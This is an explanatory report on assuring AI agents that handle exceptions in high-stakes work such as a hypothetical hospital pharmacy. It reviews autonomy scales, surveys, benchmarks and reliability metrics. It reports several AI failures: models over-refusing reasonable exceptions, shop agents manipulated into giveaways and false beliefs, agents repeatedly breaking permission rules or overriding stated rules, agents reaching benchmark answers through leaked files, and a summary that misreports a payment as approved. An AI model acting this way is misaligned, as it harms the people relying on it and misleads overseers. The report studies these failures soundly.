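# Assurance of AI agents that handle exceptions and prepare decisions in high-stakes operations

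## What work is handed to the agent, and what would assurance of it mean?

In engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with a justification that others can inspect. Makers of aircraft software and medical devices have long had to provide it, but applying it to AI agents is newer. An agent is a language model with tools and surrounding software that chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal. It can query a database, run a calculation or send a message, and it uses the result to choose its next step.

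Organisations have started to use agents in their operations to handle exceptions and prepare decisions. An exception is a case that the normal process has stopped because its rules do not settle it. The agent finds out why the case stopped, then resolves it or passes it on. When preparing a decision, the agent gathers, selects and summarises the material a person will use to decide, and often drafts the recommendation.

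### An invented hospital pharmacy

In a hypothetical hospital pharmacy, automatic checks stop 200 medicine orders a day. Four of these are for high-risk medicines, such as anticoagulants and insulin, where a wrong dose can kill. An agent handles each stopped order first. It reads the patient's record, checks stock, contacts the ward, and then either resolves the order or prepares a file for a pharmacist.

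Most of the work is routine. For example, an order for a 500 mg tablet stops because the pharmacy has only 250 mg tablets left. The agent confirms that the two products contain the same drug in the same form, changes the order to two tablets and releases it.

One of the day's four high-risk orders takes longer. A doctor has ordered 80 mg of enoxaparin, an anticoagulant injection, twice a day for a man with a clot in his lung. The hospital's protocol sets each dose at 1 mg per kilogram of body weight, and cuts the injections to one a day if the patient's estimated kidney clearance is below 30 ml a minute. The check stops the order because the patient's record lists two weights, 80 kg and 68 kg, and there is no rule for choosing between them. The agent then takes the following steps.

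1. It looks up where the weights came from. The patient gave the figure of 80 kg himself on admission, and a nurse entered 68 kg from a bed scale a day later.
2. It calculates kidney clearance for both, since the formula scales with weight. The result is 34 ml a minute at 80 kg and 29 at 68 kg, so the two weights fall on either side of the limit.
3. It works out the doses: 80 mg twice a day on the first weight, 68 mg once a day on the second. The daily total is 160 mg in one case and 68 mg in the other.
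4. It checks that the pharmacy has syringes for either dose.
5. It asks the ward for a fresh weight. A nurse weighs the patient again and reports 68 kg.
6. It writes a one-page file with both weights, both calculations, the nurse's reply and a recommendation of 68 mg once a day, and places it in the pharmacist's queue.

The pharmacist reads the file, calls the doctor and changes the order. If the agent had used the first weight in the record, the file would have looked just as tidy, but the recommended daily dose would have been more than double the correct one.

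### Acting on a case and preparing a decision

The tablet order was exception handling from start to finish. The enoxaparin order also began as an exception, but the agent's part ended in decision preparation because a pharmacist made the final decision. Three more made-up cases show the same distinction in other sectors.

A bank's screening software holds a payment because the recipient's name resembles one on a sanctions list. An agent that handles the exception compares dates of birth and addresses, finds that the names belong to different people, and releases the payment. An agent that prepares the decision gives an analyst the same comparison, and the payment stays on hold until the analyst releases it.

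A maintenance crew asks a grid control room to switch off a line on Thursday, and the planning software rejects the request because a neighbouring line is already out of service. An agent could move the work to the following week. Or it could gather the load forecast, the crew's reasons and a network study for the outage planner, who may have reason to approve Thursday anyway.

A pilot asks for a route through airspace that the military has closed until noon. An agent can put the closure times, the traffic and the weather on the controller's screen. The controller, who may have half a minute to read this information, issues the clearance.

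When an agent handles exceptions, its mistakes are actions, such as a payment that has already been sent. When it prepares decisions, its mistakes are gaps or slants in what somebody reads, and they do harm only through that person's decision. The two kinds of work can be hard to separate, however. *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making* (Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou, 2026), a review of agents in operational work, points out that agents often produce recommendations in a form that software can already execute, so the text that proposes a remedy may be identical to the text that carries it out. The review therefore distinguishes a decision's purpose from where it takes effect. A wrong diagnosis that only delays the next step is recoverable, but the same diagnosis may not be if it triggers an automatic response. In the pharmacy, the difference between the two kinds of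 work could depend on whether the recommended dose appears beside a button that enters it.

### Five levels of authority

How far an agent may go is its authority level. The table applies five levels to the enoxaparin order.

| Authority level | What the agent may do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collect the weights, the kidney results and the ward's reply | Work out the dose, decide, enter the order |
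| Recommend | Also propose 68 mg once a day | Decide and enter the order |
| Act after approval | Enter the new dose once a pharmacist approves it | Approve or refuse each change |
| Act within limits, subject to later audit | Change and release orders inside set limits, for example only to lower a dose | Set the limits and check cases afterwards |
| Act alone | Change and release any stopped order | Set the policy and answer for the results |

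Such ladders descend from research on human operators. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Within one system, designers can automate each function to a different degree, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The five authority levels put these functions on a single scale. "Gather" covers the first two functions, "recommend" adds the third, and the remaining levels differ in how freely the agent performs the fourth.

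A single level of automation doesn't show how much the agent does before the human decides. At the level "recommend", the pharmacist makes every decision, but bases it on information the agent gathered with almost no human involvement. Parasuraman and his colleagues judged any design primarily by its effect on human performance, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

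Recent schemes for AI agents start from the person's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five user roles, in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The paper's main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a narrow task. The roles do not match the authority levels one to one, because they grade the user's involvement in the whole task. For instance, approval appears at the bottom of the scale, where the agent needs the user's agreement before carrying out any of its suggestions, and again near the top, where it asks only about blockers and consequential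 steps.

The scheme closest to the five levels is a framework used at ExxonMobil, described in *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026). It rates what an agent can do and what it may do on separate five-step scales. Reviewers first assess capability, which limits how much permission the agent can be given. They then consider impact, reversibility and accountability, and choose a permission level at which the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, they send the application back for redesign. The paper compares agents to employees. A junior pharmacist, for example, may be capable of changing an enoxaparin dose but still need a signature.

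Their middle level covers two rows of the table. It lets an agent act with approval, or without it if people can reverse the action or limit the harm. An agent could therefore change software in a version-controlled repository without approval, but not send a control command to a chemical plant. By that test, a released medicine order is reversible only until a nurse gives the dose, which may be five minutes or an hour later. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay in the lower three levels.

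*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) notes that no standard scale of agent autonomy exists. Its own scale runs from a system that can conduct one automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight, so the range of tasks and the freedom from oversight increase together. In operations the two can vary separately. For example, an agent that only makes tablet substitutions could make them without oversight.

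A hospital should therefore set authority by class of case, and one agent may hold several levels of authority at once. It might act within limits on tablet strengths, for example, but only recommend on the four high-risk orders. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from a research centre at MIT's business school, sorts decisions in a similar way, by how ambiguous they are and how serious a mistake would be. At One NZ, a telecommunications company and the briefing's main example, agents upgrade plans and open support tickets for customers, within guardrails that start with a rule never to get a customer's price wrong. An agent only recommends how to balance power use across the network, where the company has to trade off service against cost. The briefing draws on interviews with executives at nine companies, so it is better evidence of how firms design these arrangements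 than of how well they work.

### How far such agents are in use

The most useful official count is a survey of 196 UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 80% of the firms already deploy agents. Most of these agents are at the table's "recommend" level, and people decide and execute. Only 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected to let agents approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting their plans.

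The word "deploy" is used loosely, though. A global survey summarised in *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, found that over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% were past the pilot stage. A survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government by the consultancy EY suggests much bolder use. Metro.cz's *Průzkum EY* reports that 41% of organisations allow agents to make or approve major business decisions, and 21% let them start financial transactions. EY did not confine its survey to finance, which may explain part of the gap. The regulators' figures deserve more weight for regulated, high-stakes work, but applying them to hospitals or control rooms is guesswork.

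*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. This is under a strict definition, in which a fully autonomous agent can perform all tasks without oversight or control.

### Evidence, maturity and monitoring

Suppose the pharmacy tests its agent on 1,000 old orders and finds that 970 answers are right. This is evidence about the system, but it is easy to overrate because the 30 errors could include every high-risk order. If 2% of orders are high-risk, the sample contains about 20 of them.

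Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability (how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent does its task, beyond its average success) means little without a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They count unacceptable ways of reaching an answer as failures. An agent that reached 68 mg by inventing a kidney result would therefore have failed, while one that found the weights irreconcilable and passed the order to a pharmacist would have succeeded. They add that evidence holds only for the exact configuration tested, so after any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow, somebody has to record the change and retest whatever it affects.

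Whether anybody does so depends on the hospital. Governance maturity is how far an organisation can reliably approve, supervise, change and stop its AI systems, in practice as well as in policy. Published maturity models grade it in steps. The 970 right answers don't show who may switch the agent off on a Saturday night, or whether the pharmacy would be told that its supplier had replaced the underlying model. The supplier problem is common. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rate as highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's summary, and only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving their cloud providers.

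Mature governance isn't evidence that an agent works correctly, either. One NZ sensibly requires every agent it deploys to have a named business owner who is accountable for its outcomes. A hospital could adopt the same rule, keep a faultless change log and rehearse the shutdown every month, and its agent could still pick the wrong weight.

Monitoring after deployment covers problems that tests and organisation charts can't show in advance. One is degradation, which is any fall in the quality of an agent's work after deployment, including one caused by something outside the agent. For example, if the hospital moves measured weights to a new field in the record and the agent keeps reading the old field, its work gets worse, even if nobody has changed the agent and it did well on last year's orders.

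But monitoring begins only once the agent is working on real patients, and it detects only what somebody has decided to measure. A chart of orders cleared per hour would not reveal the problem with the weights. Rare faults also take a long time to detect. With four high-risk orders a day, a fault that affects one in fifty of them appears about once every twelve or thirteen days. Monitoring also needs records that let a reviewer judge the agent's decisions. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou distinguish a complete trace, which lets a reviewer reconstruct what the agent consulted and did, from a sufficient one, which shows that the evidence supported the decision at the time. A log of the enoxaparin case could be complete and show that the agent relied on a weight the patient had guessed. Somebody then needs the authority to act on that finding, which is again a matter of maturity.

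An assurance case, the structured argument that links a claim about a system in a stated use to the evidence for it, therefore has to draw on all of the test results, the organisation's abilities and the monitoring. In practice, organisations often have some of these without the others. In EY's survey, 65% of organisations said they could stop an agent or withdraw its access immediately, and 52% said they watched most or all of their agents in real time. Only 6% said they could monitor agents, detect their errors and restore operations afterwards. Executives were describing their own organisations, so the true shares may well be lower.

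## Why are exceptions harder for an agent than routine cases?

The pharmacy's agent sees only the orders that the automatic checks have stopped. This creates a selection effect, because many of the easy orders pass the checks and never reach the agent. A score on ordinary orders is therefore poor evidence of how the agent will do on stopped ones.

### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose a supplier tests an agent on 1,000 orders, of which 950 are routine and 50 are exceptions. The agent gets 99.5% of the routine orders right and 80% of the exceptions. Its overall score is

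0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 80% = 98.5%

The agent has made about 15 mistakes, ten of them on the 50 exceptions. It gets one exception in five wrong, but this barely lowers its overall score. Even if it got only 60% of the exceptions right, it would still score 97.5% overall.

A hospital that buys this agent to handle its stopped orders sends it only exceptions. At 80% accuracy, the agent would get 40 of the 200 daily orders wrong. The supplier's figure was accurate for the mix and frequency of cases in its test, known as the operational profile, but the pharmacy has a different profile. Many of the pharmacy's stopped orders are as easy as the tablet substitution, so 80% may be too low for the 200 as a whole. But the same problem then arises within the 200, because an agent could get all four high-risk orders wrong and still score 98%.

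An agent can earn much of its benchmark score on routine work. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026) tests language models as assistants in public transport kiosks and compares them with a fixed script that calls the route planner and the fare calculator in the same order every time. The script scored 93.5 on routing and 91.7 on fares, but 52.1 on cases that depended on time. Its overall score of 77.1 was higher than one language model's. The other models gained most of their advantage over the script on cases that required more than passing on a tool's output.

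Mistakes on hard cases also tend to recur. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, ran each model several times on the same simulated situations. In 256 pairings of a model and a situation, the agent broke a permission rule, and in 68% of these it did so in at least two runs. Agents opened the guidance on consent in 76% of runs and often broke it anyway, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the repeated mistakes. An agent that scores 80% on exceptions could therefore be failing every time on one kind of case.

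### Agents that refuse too much

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) compares how people and language models respond when there is a good reason to break a rule. It starts from the idea in economics that no contract or policy can specify what to do in every situation, so somebody has to judge the cases its writers did not foresee.

The researchers wrote ten short scenarios, each with six levels of severity. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the severity. In another, a company takes back shirts only in their original condition, and a customer's shirt arrived torn. In December 2024, 303 adults in the United States answered all ten scenarios online, each at a randomly chosen level, with a yes or no and an explanation. The researchers asked 13 models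 from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic the same questions.

People often made exceptions, especially when the violation was small. For example, 92.3% would buy flour that was one cent over the price limit, and 72.7% would accept a torn shirt. When a pizza chain delivered only within ten miles, 59.6% approved an order 0.01 miles beyond the limit, but only 9.4% approved one 15 miles beyond it. In many of the combinations, the models refused almost every time, however small the violation. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations, Claude models in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48.

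DiSorbo and his colleagues then tried three ways of bringing the models' decisions closer to people's. Telling a model to reason within an ethical framework changed little. Asked to weigh consequences, GPT-4o refused the flour at $10.01 because the friend might be upset about the extra cent. Asked to consider virtues, it refused because keeping to the limit showed trustworthiness. The other two methods were chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, in this case the participants' answers. The table shows the average gap between the refusal rates of models and people, in percentage points.

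| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.3 | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 40.6 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on yes/no answers | – | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with explanations | – | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| The same, tested on other scenarios | – | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Fine-tuning helped, even on scenarios outside the training examples. The tuned models' refusals followed the human pattern across levels of severity, so the models had not simply learned to say yes more often. The researchers describe explanations as critical, but that is true only of GPT-4o. Gemini did slightly better with plain yes/no answers. The comparison for GPT-4o is also uneven, because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets, leaving only four scenarios for one method and five for the other. The researchers suspect that the platform rejected the traffic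 scenario because it involved physical danger. A hospital fine-tuning a model on overdoses might have the same problem.

This doesn't prove that the models were wrong to refuse. The study measured how far their decisions were from what most lay participants would do, and most laypeople can be mistaken about a specialist rule. The enoxaparin patient's kidney clearance was 29 ml a minute against a limit of 30. Someone who would accept going a cent over a price limit might also accept a clearance 1 ml a minute too low, and the patient would then get two injections a day instead of one. DiSorbo and his colleagues accept that professionals may follow policy more closely than laypeople, and that rigidity may be preferable where an exception has serious legal consequences.

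*AIReg-Bench* (2025) compared ten models with human experts in judging how well descriptions of AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. Some of the models tended to be more lenient than the experts.

The yes-or-no format also affects the results. GPT-4o's full reply about the flour was to leave it on the shelf and tell the friend about the price. The study counted this as a refusal, but in an operation that reply is close to passing the case on, which is often the right thing to do. The scenarios were also only a few sentences long, nobody could ask a question, and little was at stake in most of them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the one a hospital buys may behave differently. The hospital can check with little effort by writing 60 such prompts about its own rules and comparing the model's answers with its pharmacists'.

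### Agents that concede too much

The opposite failure is to grant exceptions too freely. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt by chat with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, employees talked it into numerous discount codes. It also gave away goods, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube, and sold metal cubes at a loss. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

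Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the following months, when the shop ran on newer models and had better tools. The agent could now always see what it had paid for an item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts these compulsory checks among the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared during this period.

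Anthropic also gave the agent a manager, a second agent. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole price. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic concluded that they had many of the same blind spots.

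A check by the same model can still help. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a second copy of the agent's model checked an airline agent's actions against the company's written policy. The share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This checker may have been more useful than the shop's manager because it had written rules to compare each action with, whereas the manager had sales targets.

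Even the improved shop agent was easy to mislead. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the manager agent. The shop agent believed this and ended up announcing that a member of staff had become the chief executive. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, and they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. These testers were trying to fool the agent, mostly for fun, which hospital staff are unlikely to do. But ward staff who need a bed by noon have a reason to leave out an awkward detail.

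An agent can also be lenient when nobody is pressuring it. Andon Labs has an agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that manages a San Francisco shop with human staff. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the agent wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent gave warnings and arranged training for months, and recommended dismissal only after the company told it to look up its own rules.

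Anthropic suspects that the models were soft about discounts because training them to be helpful makes them too ready to please customers. The set-up probably also helps explain why they were so much stricter about flour. In DiSorbo's scenarios, the rule was part of the question and nobody argued with the answer. In the office shop, the agent had a general instruction to make a profit, and customers kept asking for favours. This is only a plausible explanation, because the models and tasks differed too.

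Telling an agent to follow rules more strictly can help in one task and do harm in another. In the poker experiments of *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), an agent often stated a betting rule correctly and then overrode it because the hand seemed weak. Instructing it to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. The same instruction could make the agent with the torn shirt even less reasonable.

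### What a test set for exceptions must contain

A test set for exceptions has to reveal both kinds of failure. The table gives examples for the pharmacy.

| Kind of case | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Rare type | An order for insulin at five times the usual strength, which the hospital sees once or twice a year | Confirm the strength and prepare a file for a pharmacist |
| Conflicting rules | The kidney protocol calls for one injection a day, but a specialist's plan in the record calls for two | Show both and ask who has the final say |
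| Missing data | An enoxaparin order for a patient with no recent kidney result | Ask the ward for a blood test |
| Case to pass on | Two recorded weights for a patient whom nurses cannot weigh | Give a pharmacist both calculations |
| Reason to mislead | A ward in a hurry writes that the consultant has approved a dose, but the record contains no approval | Hold the order and ask the consultant |
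| Harmless look-alike | An order that resembles one of the above, but has all its data and approvals | Resolve it without delay |

Tests of exception handling need to include harmless cases, because an agent that passed everything to a pharmacist would otherwise look excellent. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) balanced its tests with such cases. It studied actions that look proper but break a policy because the deciding fact is missing from what the agent can see. A filter that examined only the content of an action judged 68.8% of cases correctly, while a system that could also consult the state of the organisation's data reached 93.0%. Cases with missing data therefore test the agent's connections to hospital records as well as the model.

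Some faults appear only when an agent handles cases in sequence. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave small models a series of requests that included two similar ones, only one of which had the necessary approval. After correctly releasing the approved request, some models also released the other. In a refund test, a model's closing summary listed both payments as approved by a manager, although only one was. A pharmacy agent might make the same mistake with two insulin orders on the same morning, so part of the test should replay whole shifts of cases in their original order.

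A year of old orders may contain only one or two examples of a rare type and few known attempts to mislead, so pharmacists will have to write some of the cases in the table themselves. Agents tend to repeat their mistakes, so twenty different rare cases are more informative than twenty copies of one. The number needed in each class depends on the error rate the hospital wants to rule out.

The answer key needs as much care as the cases. Test writers can easily lose a policy's qualifiers when they turn it into questions. In *BMMS* (2026), language models lost qualifiers when extracting rules from documents, and the resulting tests counted too many violations. This is especially damaging in a test of exceptions, because the right answer often depends on words such as "unless" and "except". Wu and Gong also had people review all 600 records of what the agents did, and the reviewers changed 5.3%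 of the original labels. A hospital could have two pharmacists answer each case separately. Where they disagree, the agent's right response may be to pass the case on.

The hospital should then report results for each kind of case. It should count wrongly released orders separately from wrongly held ones, because a wrongly released order can kill a patient, while holding an order takes some of a pharmacist's time and may delay a dose.

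### When the hardest cases also go to the machine

Until recently, automation left the hardest cases to people. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. She argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge less well when they seldom need it. Operators also need time to learn what the plant is doing, and those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to do this. Someone who has to take over suddenly is therefore out of practice and short of information when the work is most demanding.

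Bainbridge also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. An organisation that gives exceptions to a language model trained to follow instructions may be making the same mistake.

Giving exceptions to an agent changes the automation problem Bainbridge described. First, the pharmacists lose not only the easy orders but also the moderately difficult ones, on which they learned to recognise dangerous orders. Second, the agent decides which cases are hard enough for a person. In the plants Bainbridge wrote about, an alarm could call the operator, but an agent that doesn't recognise a difficult order won't pass it on. If the agent has the authority to release orders, no pharmacist sees the mistake before the order is released.

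For now, the pharmacists can judge such orders because they spent years resolving them. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on skills that operators had learned under manual control and the next generation would lack. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument, saying that engineers often treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, although procedures and automation depend on people's ability to adapt.

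One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. The pharmacy could similarly send one in ten stopped orders straight to a pharmacist, without the agent's file. That would be 20 orders a day, or two hours' work at six minutes each, and the hospital could compare the pharmacists' independent answers with the agent's. But only one high-risk order would arrive this way every two or three days, so pharmacists would need simulated ones as well. Bainbridge noted that simulation is also limited, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

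## How reliable are current agents, and how is reliability measured?

An average success rate shows how often an agent fails, but not whether it fails on the same cases each time. Suppose the pharmacy's stopped orders come in five equally common kinds, and two agents each get 80% of the orders right. Agent A has an 80% chance of getting any given order right, while Agent B always gets four kinds right and the fifth wrong.

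The hospital now runs each order five times as a test. Agent A succeeds all five times on 0.8⁵ = 33% of orders, and agent B on 80%. This measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The share of airline tasks that *PolicyGuard* counted as correct in all four attempts was an example of pass^4. Another measure, pass@k, requires only one success in k attempts. That suits a programmer who can run an agent five times and keep the version that works, but not a pharmacy, which can't take back a wrong dose once a patient has received it.

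*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, outcome consistency. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the mean over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Agent B scores 1 on every order, including those it gets wrong, because (2 × 0 − 1)² is also 1.

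| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 99.97% | 80% |
| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 33% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

Agent B is easier to manage because the hospital can identify the kind of order it gets wrong and send those orders to a pharmacist. Until the hospital does so, the agent mishandles every order of that kind, so a high consistency score doesn't prove that an agent works well.

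The formula above comes from the published version of the paper. An earlier preprint's formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five scored the same as an even split. The preprint's consistency figures are too low and aren't comparable with the new ones. The corrected score is also biased when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but over three runs it would average 0.33, since three runs can't split evenly.

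### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues identified four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and turned them into twelve measures of agent reliability.

To measure consistency, the researchers compare outcomes, but also which kinds of action the agent takes from run to run, in what order, and how much time and money it uses. If the pharmacy agent asks the ward for a new weight before calculating the dose on Monday, but after calculating it on Tuesday, the change in order makes its work harder to audit, even when both doses are right.

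Robustness is accuracy under disturbed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. The disturbances are faults in the agent's tools, changes in the format of its data, and reworded instructions with the same meaning. An agent that gets 80% of orders right normally and 72% when ward staff phrase their messages differently scores 0.9.

Predictability concerns the agent's confidence in its own work, which it rates from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration measures how well these ratings match the results. If an agent is perfectly calibrated, the answers it gives 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Discrimination is the probability that a random success received a higher rating than a random failure, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. One that is right on 80% of orders and reports 80% confidence every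 time has perfect calibration, but its ratings don't help a pharmacist choose which orders to check. Another might report 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one. It is badly overconfident, but a pharmacist who checked everything below 97% would catch every mistake. The Brier score, based on the squared gap between confidence and result, reflects both calibration and discrimination, and the researchers use it as their overall figure for predictability.

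Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is about how much damage failures do. A language model reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules, such as changing a booking without the customer's consent. The score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious violations are rare, and an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They treat safety as a hard constraint that good scores elsewhere cannot offset. But their safety score is also an average and has the same weakness. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with the gravest violations in 1% would both score 0.99,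 so a hospital should read the records of serious violations one by one.

### How the researchers tested 15 models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues used two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database under a written policy. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

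The researchers ran each task five times, turning off the models' random sampling where the supplier allowed it. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typing errors and abbreviations, and changed the names and formats in the agent's tools.

The paper's test of robustness to faults made 20% of tool calls go wrong, mostly through timeouts and server errors. In the code printed in the paper, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so if the code ran as printed, the agent met a fault on only about 2% of its calls. Most models scored close to 1, but this is weak evidence of how an agent would cope if a hospital's record system went down for an hour.

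Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that agents could reach the answers to the GAIA benchmark during testing. A file the agent could open contained the correct answer, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The Princeton team closed these routes before publishing its final results. A hospital that tests an agent by replaying old orders could make the same mistake, since the patient's record may already contain the dose that the pharmacist finally chose.

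### What the results show

The table gives results for six of the models on the 26 airline tasks. The results come from the tracker's *Provider* page for Google and its pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Average success | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording | Runs without a violation |
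|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 97% |

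With only 26 tasks, small differences between models mean little. The percentages fit three runs per task rather than five, since 79.5% is 62 of 78 runs and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. If each task was run three times, a consistency of 0.83 means that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks. It then succeeded on all three runs for 18 or 19 tasks (69% or 73%), well below its average success rate of 79.5%.

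An agent that fails most of its runs can still score fairly well on reliability. Claude 3 Haiku's overall reliability score was 0.70, although it got four-fifths of its runs wrong and broke a rule in 64% of them. It was fairly consistent because it failed most tasks every time, and rewording the tasks didn't reduce its success rate because that rate was already low.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of fast progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The GAIA results support this well. Accuracy rose from 52.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while overall reliability rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. But "small" understates the improvement on τ-bench, where overall reliability rose from 0.70 with Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 with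 GPT-5.5, closing almost two-thirds of the gap to a perfect score.

The kind of task may explain part of the difference. An airline agent has a fixed set of tools and few ways to handle a request, while an agent answering a GAIA question can go anywhere on the web. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 scores the model's combined consistency at 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The pharmacy's tablet substitutions resemble the airline tasks. An order that no protocol foresaw may be closer to GAIA, so a hospital shouldn't assume that an agent that is consistent on substitutions will be as consistent on such orders.

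Models have become better at estimating how often they are right, but not reliably better at telling which answers are wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest outcome consistency in the table but a discrimination of only 0.52. If it scored the same in the pharmacy, sending its low-confidence orders to a pharmacist would work little better than picking orders at random. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, which is useful, but it still often gave a failure as high a confidence rating as a success.

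Rewording the customer's messages reduced success more than technical faults did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0.84 means its success rate fell from 82% to about 69% when the customer wrote carelessly, as people on a busy ward often do.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and were sometimes less consistent. The researchers suggest that a more capable model has more ways to solve a problem, so it varies more from run to run. On hard GAIA questions, Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions, which made time and cost harder to predict.

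### How errors add up over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time looks very good until it has to take many steps. If a case needs 20 steps, every step has to be right, and one step has no effect on another, it succeeds with probability

0.99²⁰ = 0.82

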